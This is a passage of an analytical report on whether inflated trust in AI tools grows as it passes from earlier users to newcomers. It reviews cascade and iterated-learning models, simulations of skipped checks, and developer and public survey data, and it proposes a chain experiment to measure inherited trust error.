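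*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved a more general result of this kind. In iterated learning, each person learns from what the previous person produced, and then produces something for the next. The paper is about languages, but the mathematics also applies to opinions. Each learner starts with a prior, which is how likely she thinks each possibility is before she sees any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule. If she then picks a possibility at random, with chances that match her updated beliefs, the chain converges to the prior. The amount of evidence each learner receives doesn't change where the chain ends up.

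Suppose newcomers think there is a 75% chance that a tool is reliable, and each hears one report from one earlier user. Users who consider the tool reliable give a good report 70% of the time, and users who consider it unreliable give a bad one 70% of the time. A newcomer is 87.5% sure that the tool is reliable after a good report and 56% sure after a bad one, and she comes to consider it reliable with that probability. If all the first users consider the tool reliable, the share who think so falls to 78% in the next generation and 75% in the one after. If none of them do, the share rises to 66% and then 74%.

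Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners instead always choose the possibility they think most likely, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information each person passes on. In the example, a newcomer who hears one bad report still thinks the tool is probably reliable, so everyone concludes that it is. A moderately favourable expectation can therefore become a unanimous opinion without anyone exaggerating. If each newcomer hears two reports from the same person, she changes her mind when both are bad, and the share who consider the tool reliable settles at 85%.

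If people generally expect too much of AI tools, correcting one tool's reputation might help only for a few cohorts. But the learners in this model never use what they have opinions about. Real users can come across a tool's mistakes, which pull their beliefs towards its actual reliability.

### Information cascades

People may also learn from what others do without hearing their reasons. Banerjee (1992) and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that copying can make sense for each person and still lead a whole crowd to the wrong choice.

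Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private impression of whether the tool is good, and that impression has a 70% chance of being right. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not those people's impressions. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own impression.

1. The first person follows her own impression.
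2. The second does too. If his impression differs from the first person's choice, the evidence is balanced, so he goes with his own.
3. If both adopted the tool, the third person knows that both had a good impression. Even if hers is bad, the evidence is two to one in favour, so she adopts it.
4. The third person would have adopted the tool either way, so her choice tells the fourth person nothing. The fourth faces the same two-to-one evidence and adopts it as well, and so does everyone after that.

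The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. The other 42% of the time they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. So about 16% of cascades are wrong (0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09)). The chance that a cascade has begun by the tenth person is almost 99%.

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, undecided people toss a coin, and about 25% of cascades are wrong. The third person follows the second, even though the second may have adopted the tool only because of the coin toss. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people who overrate their own judgement can improve later people's decisions, because their choices reveal what they themselves thought.

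Even the 25% error rate is better than the 30% of someone who decides alone. But if 21 people shared their impressions and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range of options, and only one pays off. Some have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. Even a near miss earns nothing, so people who copy an earlier choice copy it exactly.

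### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on the impressions of the two people who started it, however many others join. Suppose an independent tester publishes an unfavourable result that is as informative as one person's impression. The next person with a bad impression then has two pieces of evidence on each side, so she follows her own impression and rejects the tool. Later users can again learn from other people's choices, and the crowd may end up rejecting the tool.

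A few such public results can make a large difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that the thousandth person would be in the correct cascade when impressions are right 75% of the time. It was 81% with no public results, 86% with an average of one per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

They also describe a village in New Mexico where 60% of growers had adopted a new hybrid corn by 1947, two years after its introduction. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, but within another two years only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Anyone who ate the corn could notice the problem. A cascade in favour of an AI tool may last longer if the tool's errors are hard to see.

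New versions of an AI tool can also break a cascade. In an example in the 2021 review, there is a 10% chance that the choice's true value is redrawn before the 101st person decides, and so a 5% chance that it changes. That person follows her own impression instead of the crowd, and the crowd's behaviour eventually reverses a little over 9% of the time, so some reversals happen even though the true value has not changed. A drop in a tool's use after an update therefore does not by itself show that the update made the tool worse.

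Cascades don't always form. According to the review, people eventually make the right choice if some of them receive almost conclusive evidence and act on it. A few users who test a tool thoroughly could be those people. But if gathering evidence takes even a little effort or money, people eventually stop gathering it and the crowd stops learning.

A cascade by itself doesn't make people's confidence grow. A newcomer who understands the cascade is 84% sure that the tool is good after two people have adopted it, and no surer after a million have. But if she mistakes the first ten adopters for independent judges, she will be more than 99.9% sure. These figures are her confidence that the tool is good, not the accuracy she expects of it, so they aren't trust errors as the chain equation defines them. However, a crowd of copying users raises w if it also makes newcomers give more weight to favourable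 reports.

### Misjudging the accuracy of a shared AI signal

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added AI to the cascade model. In its version, users decide one after another whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression of the story and sees the verdicts of earlier users and an AI prediction that is the same for everyone.

The outcome depends on how accurate people believe the AI is. If they think it is at least as accurate as their own impressions, the first user follows it and so does everyone else. If they think it is less accurate, some private impressions still influence the verdicts before a cascade starts. The table uses the researchers' formula to show how often the crowd ends up with the right verdict when private impressions are right 70% of the time.

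| AI's actual accuracy | Users think the AI is less accurate than they are | Users think it is at least as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 75% | 82% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

In this example, trusting a weak AI too much lowers the crowd's accuracy by 22 percentage points, while trusting a strong one too little lowers it by 8. A crowd that overtrusts a weak AI also does worse than one without any AI. When the AI is wrong, a crowd that still uses its own impressions reaches the right verdict 62% of the time, but a crowd that defers to the AI never does.

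Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an experiment that had produced 480 sequences of judgements, with 11 participants in each. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's own impressions only about 51.5%. Users who knew these figures would have followed the AI from the start. Yet the average participant gave the AI's prediction about half as much weight as their own impression, but the same weight as three or four earlier users' verdicts. About 20% of participants gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impressions. Most people in this experiment relied on the AI too little, so it provides no evidence that overtrust is common.

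The researchers simulated two remedies. Giving each user a separate AI prediction worked well even when users trusted the AI too much. The share of cases in which the crowd overcame a wrong prediction rose from zero to about 97%. That result assumes that the predictions err independently, which may not hold for AI models trained on much the same data. The other remedy was calling an expert when a crowd took unusually long to agree, since slow agreement suggests that the AI may be wrong. It helped much less when users trusted the AI too much, because they agreed at once and nobody called the expert.

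This model treats people's belief about the AI's accuracy as fixed, so it can't show whether that belief becomes more inflated. But it does show how inflated trust can hide evidence that the AI is less accurate than people believe. If everyone follows the AI, a newcomer sees complete agreement and may take it as confirmation that the AI is right.

### What happens when people see others skip checks

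*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) comes closest to combining trust, checking and influence between users. Its author is not the Shreyan Biswas whose experiment measured how people update their beliefs about an AI assistant. The paper simulates 400 users who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a user can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it first.

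In the simulation, users choose whichever option looks best to them, with some randomness, and then update their trust in the AI. Checking an answer shows them whether it was right, partly right or wrong. Accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker signal that tends to be too optimistic. The simulation measures over-reliance by how often users accept wrong answers unchecked, with partly right answers counting half.

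Task difficulty and AI quality set the starting level. Over-reliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest when the AI was poor. On equally hard tasks with a good AI, it was 0.16.

### Sharing experiences and sharing opinions

Biswas then connected the users and let them learn from each other, first by sharing their experiences of the AI. Their levels of trust became more similar, but the average barely moved. Over-reliance stayed between 0.30 and 0.31, whether the network was random or had a few very well-connected users. Even when the best-connected users started with very high trust, average trust ended at 0.516, compared with 0.513 otherwise. These users passed on their record of right and wrong answers, which was no better than anyone else's.

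A group's average trust can change when its members influence one another. Suppose one of ten users believes the tax tool is right 90% of the time, and the other nine believe it is right 70% of the time. The average is 72%. If the nine all move halfway towards the enthusiast and she ignores them, the average rises to 81%. But Biswas proves that averaging opinions leaves the group's average unchanged if everyone's opinion has the same total influence on the group.

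In the simulation, the best-connected users shifted average trust when they shared opinions:

| Best-connected users | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Start with unusually high trust | 0.549 |
| No link between connections and trust | 0.530 |
| Start with unusually low trust | 0.455 |

The cautious group also reduced over-reliance from 0.299 to 0.272. The trusting group had little effect on behaviour, because most users in this setting already trusted the AI enough to accept its answers. An influential reviewer who describes what happened when she tested a tool may therefore inflate trust less than one who only says how good she thinks it is.

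### When skipping checks becomes normal

Social proof had a much larger effect. Biswas made accepting answers unchecked more attractive when more of a user's contacts did so. As the strength of this influence rose from zero to 0.6, the share of tasks on which users checked the AI's answer fell from 0.29 to 0.002, and over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though the AI had not become any worse.

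A simplified version shows when such a system can tip suddenly. Let u be the share of people who skip checks, P the pull of social proof, B the benefit of being careful, and θ how consistently people choose the better option. In a steady state,

u = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ × (P × u − B)))

An increase in u makes more people skip checks, but the effect is never larger than θ × P ÷ 4 times the original increase. The habit can therefore reinforce itself enough to tip only if

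θ × P > 4

Where a group starts affects where it settles only if B, the benefit of being careful, also falls within a certain range. With θ at 10 and P at 0.6, their product is 6 and the range for B is about 0.26 to 0.34. If B is 0.3, a group in which few people skip checks at first settles at 7% skipping them, and a group in which most people skip them settles at 93%.

In the full simulation, checking declined smoothly as the pull grew, even where θ × P was well above 4. Users who started with low trust ended up behaving the same way as those who started with high trust. Biswas attributes this to differences between users, to chance, and to changes in the benefit of checking as people learn. In a real organisation, checking would probably decline gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

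Less checking lowers k, which can raise the trust error in later cohorts. If k falls from 0.4 to zero in the first case of the chain, the carry-over factor rises from 0.36 to 0.6, and the error settles at 12.5 points instead of 7.8. It still levels off because newcomers give reports only half the weight.

### Which remedies worked in the simulation

Biswas tested three remedies with a poor AI, hard tasks and a social-proof strength of 0.3. "Regret" is how much worse users did than if they had always made the best choice given the AI's true reliability.

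| Change | Share of tasks on which users check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None: people see others skip checks | 4% | 0.22 |
| People also see others check | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof at 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking cut by three-quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checks visible reduced over-reliance from 0.49 to zero, and weakening social proof reduced it to 0.39. Making checking easier did not reduce regret on its own, because people still saw others accept answers without checking them.

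But the comparison favours visible checks, because Biswas gave them a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the social proof they had to overcome. Weaker visible checks brought only a partial recovery. Visible checks would probably still help, but the table can't show whether a company should spend its money on them or on faster ways to check.

The simulation reproduces some known patterns, such as lower trust among users who see a poor AI's mistakes, but Biswas didn't fit it to data from real users. The AI's quality and the connections between users never change, and nobody new joins, so the model describes one group over time, not successive cohorts. Users also skip checks because others do, whether or not they believe the AI has improved, so the collapse concerns reliance and not necessarily trust.

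### When developers respond to how much people check

The models so far assume that the system's reliability doesn't depend on its users. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) let developers choose between safe and unsafe AI, while users choose whether to adopt it and how often to check it. Users and developers tend to copy the strategies that work best for others in their own group. In this model, trust is the behaviour of checking less often, not a belief about reliability.

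Some users always adopt the AI, and others never do. A third group checks every time and stops using the AI if it was unsafe. A fourth, more trusting group checks until it has seen several safe results in a row, typically three, and then checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth group checks less after repeated unsafe results.

The model has three simple long-run outcomes:

| Outcome | When it is stable |
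|---|---|
| Developers make unsafe AI and nobody uses it | Unsafe AI does users more harm than good |
| Developers make unsafe AI and everyone uses it | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the penalty for it is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Developers make safe AI and everyone uses it | The penalty for unsafe AI is larger than the cost of safety |

The conditions for the first and third outcomes can hold at the same time. When they do, the outcome depends on where the market started.

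Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations in which the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, too small on its own to make developers build safe AI. When checking cost little, enough users kept doing it and developers made safe AI. When each check cost 0.5, against a benefit of 4 from using safe AI, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users stopped checking because the AI was safe, developers then made it less safe, and more careful users became common again until safety recovered. When a check cost 1, most users at first adopted the AI without checking, developers switched to unsafe AI, and almost everyone stopped using it.

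These thresholds depend on how the simulated users learn. When they learned from their own trial and error instead of copying others, some kept checking at higher costs, and safe AI disappeared only when a check cost about 2.

The cycles suggest another way for trust to become inflated. If well-calibrated users stop checking a tool and the developer lets its reliability slip from 85% to 70%, their trust becomes 15 points too high, although nobody has exaggerated anything. The model shows that this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also assumes that a check always reveals whether the AI is safe, and it leaves out competition between developers with different reputations.

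### Conditions for growth

The models match most closely on two conditions. The first is that newcomers rely more on other people's choices or opinions than on their own evidence. In the chain equation, this means w is close to 1, and in a cascade, earlier choices outweigh a person's own impression. In Biswas's simulation, the influence of social proof has to outweigh the benefit of checking.

The second condition is that the group gets little new evidence about the system's mistakes. Users may skip checks because checking takes too much effort, because nobody else seems to do it, or because everyone already seems to agree. Both conditions have to hold. Newcomers who copy others can still end up with accurate beliefs if enough of the people they copy have checked, and newcomers who never check inherit little error if they give others' reports little weight.

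What happens next depends on the model. In the chain equation, trust can rise to a ceiling. In a cascade, behaviour becomes uniform, but a careful observer's confidence stays the same. In iterated learning, inherited error tends to drift towards what people already expected. In the model of developers and users, overuse can end with everyone abandoning the AI.

If the trust error rises, an assessor should rule out steady promotion and a drop in the system's reliability before concluding that the error is causing its own growth.

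## Looking for the effect across real cohorts of users

If inflated trust grows as it passes from user to user, each new cohort should start with a larger trust error than the one before. The system and the task have to stay the same across cohorts, because a change in either can shift the error even if earlier users pass nothing on. The invented figures below show what growth might look like for the tax tool, with the average trust error in percentage points.

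| Users who joined in | January survey | February survey | March survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| February | – | 22 | 22 |
| March | – | – | 24 |

Each cohort starts 2 points higher than the last, yet even data this tidy wouldn't prove that the error is growing through inheritance.

### Why joining dates don't settle the question

The date on which a user joined plus the time she has used the tool always equals the date of the survey. Someone who joined in January and has two months' experience must be answering in March. As a result, two very different accounts fit the table exactly:

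- Newcomers inherit 2 points more each month, and using the tool doesn't change anyone's trust.
- Advertising adds 2 points a month to everyone's error, including that of people who haven't joined yet, and each month of use removes 2 points.

Suppose the error changes by *a* points for each month later that someone joins, *b* points for each month of use and *c* points for each calendar month. Adding any number to both *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* leaves every figure in the table the same, so a larger sample can't separate the three effects. Researchers need outside information, such as an experiment that measures how much of the error a month of use removes. Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. If every cohort's error jumps in the same week, something that happened that week probably caused it.

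Surveying newcomers before they first use the tool keeps their own experience with it from affecting the comparison. But each cohort is then surveyed at the time it joins, so a later cohort may differ because of what earlier users said or because of anything else that happened in the meantime.

Later cohorts also contain different kinds of people. Suppose enthusiasts overestimate the tool by 25 points and everyone else by 10. If enthusiasts make up 80% of the first cohort and 20% of a later one, the average overestimate falls from 22 points to 13. That fall could hide growth in the overestimate within each group.

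Stated trust can also rise while the trust error falls, if the tool improves faster than its reputation.

An assessor can deal with some of these problems by questioning newcomers every month before their first use, comparing people with similar backgrounds, and running the same 200 tax questions through the current version each time. Any remaining rise could come from advertising or press coverage.

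### What developers said from 2023 to 2026

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the longest series of surveys on AI use. The table combines several reports of its results. Figures for use come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and those for trust and favourable views up to 2025 come from Tech.co's *Survey*. Figures for distrust come from Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), and the newest ones from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

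| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| View AI tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while trust fell by 10. The exact level of trust in 2025 is uncertain, since ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 33% and 29%, and Stack Overflow later put it at 31%. All three figures are lower than those for 2024.

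People learning to program are the closest these surveys come to successive cohorts of newcomers, although many had probably used AI before. Their use of AI tools rose from 63.0% in 2024 to 73.3% in 2025, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. Stack Overflow warns that adding a neutral answer in 2025 affected the comparison. But distrust among all respondents rose by 15 points, which the new answer can't easily explain, because it should draw people away from both trust and distrust.

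In 2026, Stack Overflow asked respondents how much they trusted AI output as part of their workflow. The 14,304 people who replied chose from a new set of answers:

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
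| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow counted everyone who reported some degree of trust and announced an increase from 31% to more than 87%. But the new total includes people who trust AI only when they can check it, some of whom might have chosen "distrust" the year before. The new answer options also describe when people rely on AI, not how often they think it is right. A developer who expects 95% of outputs to be correct and one who expects 60% could both choose the most popular answer.

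The question about favourable views allows a better comparison. Favourable views were at 62% in 2026 and 60% in 2025, which suggests that the decline stopped. Unfavourable views were also about level, at roughly 21% compared with 20%.

### Who answers the developer surveys

Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents reported visiting the site less for simple questions. If the developers who trust AI most have stopped visiting, the survey will understate trust, perhaps by more each year. Responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, but these totals don't show which developers stopped responding.

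The mix of countries could also affect the results. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If Indian developers went from 20% of respondents to 10% and Americans replaced them, overall trust would fall by almost 3 points even if no one changed their mind.

Among people who use AI every day, 71% view it favourably, 9 points more than among all respondents. Daily use may have improved their opinion, or people who already liked AI may use it more. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using a survey that questions different people each year.

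### What the public says

For *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In 17 of those countries, they could compare the answers with a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, but in most of the 17 countries people had become less willing to rely on AI and considered it less trustworthy.

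The researchers think people probably discovered AI's limitations by using it, and that hype may be giving way to a more realistic view. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often the systems were right, so they can't show that the new view is more accurate. People surveyed before ChatGPT probably also had different systems in mind. The two surveys used separate samples, as Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, so the results show a general trend and not how any individual's trust changed.

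The Pew Research Center, which polls a representative panel of Americans, found a similar rise in use. According to eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Part of the increase may come from new wording, because until 2026 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one.

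Surveys of current users leave out people who don't use chatbots. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew also asked these non-users for their reasons (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Lack of interest was the most common major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy.

Reddit posts offer a different kind of evidence, because newcomers also hear about AI through them. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* used computer models to classify more than 230,000 posts from 39 AI-related forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. It reports that 31% of the posts expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and the rest neither. Of the posts that took one side, about 54% were trusting, so a newcomer who read a random selection would have found opinion almost evenly divided.

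Trust remained slightly more common than distrust throughout the period. The share of trusting posts rose modestly around several product releases in 2023, while distrust rose around an OpenAI event late that year. If each wave of users passed on more trust than it had received, we would expect trust to rise steadily, which it did not. However, the researchers counted posts rather than people, so a few frequent posters could have strongly affected the results. Their definition of trust also included integrity as well as reliability.

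People most often gave personal experience as their reason for trust or distrust, which is some evidence against the idea that they mostly repeat what others say. But they may not notice how much a system's reputation has shaped their view of their own experience, and people who rely on hearsay may be less likely to post.

### Worry about AI and doubts about its accuracy

Some of the surveys that seem to show falling trust measure worry instead. In the 17-country comparison, the share of Brazilians who felt worried about AI rose from half to 75%. That rise is weak evidence of how often they expect AI to be right. Someone may worry about losing her job because she thinks an AI tax tool is very accurate.

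Several results suggest that worry and doubts about accuracy are separate:

- People in all 47 countries trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society, according to Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.
- Americans under 30 stand out for their use of AI, but they are more likely than older adults to expect it to affect them and society badly, as Gottfried and colleagues found.
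- Among people learning to program, the share who saw AI as a threat to jobs stayed at 15.0% from 2024 to 2025, while trust in its accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

Even a question about trust can combine several attitudes. In the global survey, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, which could mean relying on its output or sharing information with it. Someone who won't give a chatbot her tax return for privacy reasons may still believe all its answers.

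### What rising use and falling trust imply

Between 2022 and 2025, use rose while stated trust fell, both among developers and in most of the 17 countries. This is evidence against the simplest version of the growth claim, that trust in AI in general rises with each new wave of users. If developers' belief in the tools' accuracy fell between 2024 and 2025 while the tools improved, their average trust error on any fixed task must have decreased. For some developers it may have become negative, meaning that they trusted the tools too little.

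The fall in trust could come from more skeptical people starting to use AI, rather than from experience correcting earlier users. Suppose 50 developers in a company use AI and 25 of them trust its accuracy. If the company then requires another 30 to use it, and only six of those trust it, the share who trust it falls from 50% to 39%, even if the original 25 are as overconfident as before.

The tasks may also have changed. Stack Overflow found that 31% of developers used AI agents in its 2025 survey and 59% did in a smaller one in April 2026. A developer who used to ask AI for single functions and now gives it whole projects may trust it less than before but overestimate it more, because the new tasks are much harder.

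Developers are also more likely than most users to find mistakes. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 66% reported spending more time fixing AI-generated code that was almost right. Their falling trust is weak evidence about people who use AI to summarise reports they never read. Trust in a particular product could also be growing even if average trust across all AI tools is falling.

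Low stated trust doesn't prevent over-reliance. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% of those in the global survey relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Unchecked use could therefore spread from one cohort to the next even while trust declines.

An AI company could follow reliance more closely by sorting its usage records by the date each account was opened. It could then see, for example, whether later cohorts accept more suggested code without editing it. But these records don't include how reliable users think the AI is, and they have the same problem with dates as the surveys.

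### An experiment that could show inheritance

An experiment can avoid these problems because the researchers decide what each cohort hears and keep everything else the same. An experiment with the tax tool could run as follows.

1. **Freeze the system.** Store the tool's answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, of which it got exactly 140 right. Each participant sees 20 of the answers, 14 of them right. No update can then change the tool's reliability during the study.
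2. **Vary the starting reviews.** Assign people at random to three arms. In one, the first generation reads reviews claiming that the tool is right nine times out of ten. In another, it reads equally long reviews giving the true figure of seven out of ten. In the last, it reads a text on another subject.
3. **Measure trust before use.** Ask each participant how many of 100 such questions the tool would get right.
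4. **Let people use the tool.** For every question, the participant gives her own answer, sees the tool's and makes a final choice. In half the chains of each arm, she then learns the correct answer. In the other half she never does.
5. **Collect a review.** Ask for the estimate again, and have each participant write a review for someone who hasn't tried the tool.
6. **Pass the reviews on.** Members of the next generation read only what the previous generation of their own chain wrote. Repeat the procedure for four generations.

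The main outcomes are people's trust error before use and the share of wrong outputs they accept. Each arm needs many separate chains that start from the same point, because a single chain of reviewers could drift up or down by chance. Separate groups in the song-download experiment by Salganik and colleagues similarly ended up with different hits.

The arm without starting reviews shows whether ordinary users can create an inflated reputation by themselves. The other two arms let us measure how much error passes from one generation to the next. Suppose newcomers in both of these arms start with the same general expectations about AI, which add 5 points to the error in each generation, and half of the previous generation's error carries over.

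| Generation | Trust error after inflated reviews | Trust error after accurate reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 2.5 |

People's general expectations pull both arms towards 10 points, so someone who saw only the arm with accurate reviews would think that inherited error was growing. These expectations add the same amount to each arm, so subtracting one arm from the other removes them. Dividing each difference by the previous one gives the carry-over factor, here 0.5. If inheritance made the error grow, the difference between the arms would increase.

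This calculation assumes that the factor is the same in both arms. The result will be too low if the inflated arm is close to the 30-point ceiling.

### How many people the experiment needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two arms, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 250 people in each arm if individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points:

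people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5² ≈ 251

That is the number for a single generation, and it assumes that everyone's estimate is independent of everyone else's. In a chain it isn't. If one participant writes an unusually glowing review, everyone who reads it may give a higher estimate, and their reviews may then influence the next generation. Ten people in the same chain therefore provide less information than ten people in ten chains. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

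1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of people per generation in each chain and ρ is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from differences between chains. If n is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large, or about 480 people in 48 chains. Adding people to existing chains soon stops helping. With ρ at 0.1, even an endless supply of participants in one chain would be worth no more than ten independent people.

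The full experiment, with three kinds of starting reviews, feedback on or off, and four generations, would need about 11,500 people. A smaller version with only the inflated and accurate reviews, and no feedback, would need about 3,800. If the carry-over factor is low, the effect will still be hard to detect in later generations, because detecting a 2.5-point difference takes four times as many people as detecting a 5-point one. It would make sense to run two generations first and continue only if there is a clear difference in the second.

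### A precedent with a passed-on skill

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* shows that a study of this kind is practical. It used network puzzles and ran 30 separate populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, an AI system took three of the eight places in the first generation. People filled the other 1,155 places, and each received about £3 for a session of around 14 minutes. At that rate, paying the participants in the smaller trust experiment would cost about £11,000, before the recruitment site's fees.

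The AI players had learned to accept early losses to get much larger gains later. In nine of the 15 populations that included them, people still used this strategy in the last generation. Of the 600 people in the other populations, only one discovered it.

The scores also allow a rough comparison with the carry-over factor. In the generation that could learn directly from the AI players, people scored about 405 points more than people in the all-human populations. Three generations later, the advantage was about 229 points, or 57% of the original, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.83 per generation. This factor is imprecise because the later advantage could be anywhere from 72 to 407 points.

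The researchers' analysis allowed for dependence within populations. To choose the number of populations, they simulated the experiment 1,000 times with 15 of each kind and found the expected effect in 96% of the runs. A trust experiment could use the same approach, with a pilot study to estimate how much chains differ.

Inflated trust might not survive as well as the puzzle strategy did. Learners could choose their demonstrators by average score, and 90% of the first generation given this choice picked an AI player. This gave good strategies an advantage that accurate reviews lack, because a reader can't see which reviewer has judged the tool's reliability correctly. In the study's computer simulation, the benefit of including AI players disappeared when learners copied someone at random.

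Which earlier users' reviews participants read could change the result of a trust experiment. It would be simplest to show them random reviews, but many sites put the most popular ones first. If enthusiastic reviews get the most votes, showing popular reviews could preserve inflated trust instead of correcting it. Researchers could test this by letting participants in some chains vote on reviews, then showing the reviews with the most votes to the next generation.

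Researchers would also have to decide how to pay reviewers. In the puzzle study, part of a player's bonus depended on how well her learners did. A similar bonus for helping newcomers estimate the tool's reliability would probably make reviewers more careful than they are on real sites, where they aren't paid for accuracy.

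## Reducing the inflation that later users inherit

Review sites, leaderboards, developers, regulators and employers can each change a different part of the chain from early users to newcomers. The chain equation gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. In its first example, the error settled at 7.8 points. The table shows where it would settle if each change were made alone.

| Who could act | Change | Long-run trust error |
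|---|---|---|
| Review sites and leaderboards | Reports no longer enlarge the error | 7.1 points |
| Developers | Experience removes 60% of the error instead of 40% | 6.6 |
| Regulators | Promotion adds 5 points instead of 10 | 3.9 |
| Organisations adopting a tool | Newcomers give reports a quarter of the weight instead of half | 3.0 |

The sizes of these changes are invented, and some changes would be much harder to make than others. Reducing promotion helps a lot in this example because promotion adds new error to every cohort.

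### Asking every user for a review

A review site can reduce self-selection by asking all users, or a random sample, for a review instead of waiting for volunteers. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises studies which found that such requests bring in people with moderate experiences. But the requests can push ratings up. Across four large retailers, ratings that customers gave after an email request were up to half a star higher than unprompted ones.

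Chen and colleagues studied Steam, a leading shop for PC games, which began asking players in October 2019 to review games they had recently played. Steam's owner doesn't publish when the request appears, but the reviews suggest that it first appears after three hours of play. After the change, players wrote 11,163 reviews at exactly 180 minutes of play and only 2,316 at 179 minutes. Before the change, the two numbers were almost equal.

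The researchers compared reviews from just before and just after the three-hour mark, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. They estimate that about 96% of the extra reviews were positive, compared with 86% of reviews just below the mark. That may accurately reflect the views of people who play for three hours, but anyone who gave up sooner never got the request for a review.

The same could happen with the tax tool. Suppose 100 people sign up and 40 leave within a month, including ten who were satisfied. Of the 60 who stay, 50 are satisfied. Surveying only the users who remain after a month would give a satisfaction rate of 83%, while surveying everyone who signed up would give 60%.

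The "less" in the study's title refers to how much a rating moves when opinion changes. Before the request, when reviews by players in their first two hours dropped 10 points, reviews from the fourth hour dropped about 7. Afterwards, they dropped only about 2. For reviews from the third hour, which the request didn't reach, the corresponding drop changed far less, from about 8 points to 6.

Steam also gives each game a label, such as "Very Positive", that changes at fixed percentages of positive reviews. When the researchers applied the same cutoffs to reviews from the fourth hour, the label fell in 42% of the 72 downturns before the request and 12% of the 32 after it. With so few downturns, the exact size of the change is uncertain.

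The reviews themselves had not clearly become less informative, because there were so many more of them. The overall score still fell when developers admitted to failures such as outages. A site that starts asking for reviews should therefore reconsider the boundaries of its labels, though more sensitive labels will give more false alarms.

Games are easier to judge than many AI answers, and asking more people doesn't correct for errors that users miss. The site would do better to wait until users could have learned the outcome, then ask how many answers they checked and how many of those were wrong. It can check the reported error rate against the tool's measured one.

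### Showing recent ratings and who wrote them

Showing ratings for only the current version keeps an old reputation from passing to a changed product. Apple's App Store reset ratings at every update until 2017, which discouraged developers from updating their apps, according to a study cited by Chen and colleagues. Showing a recent score beside the lifetime score, as Steam does with ratings from the past 30 days, avoids this problem.

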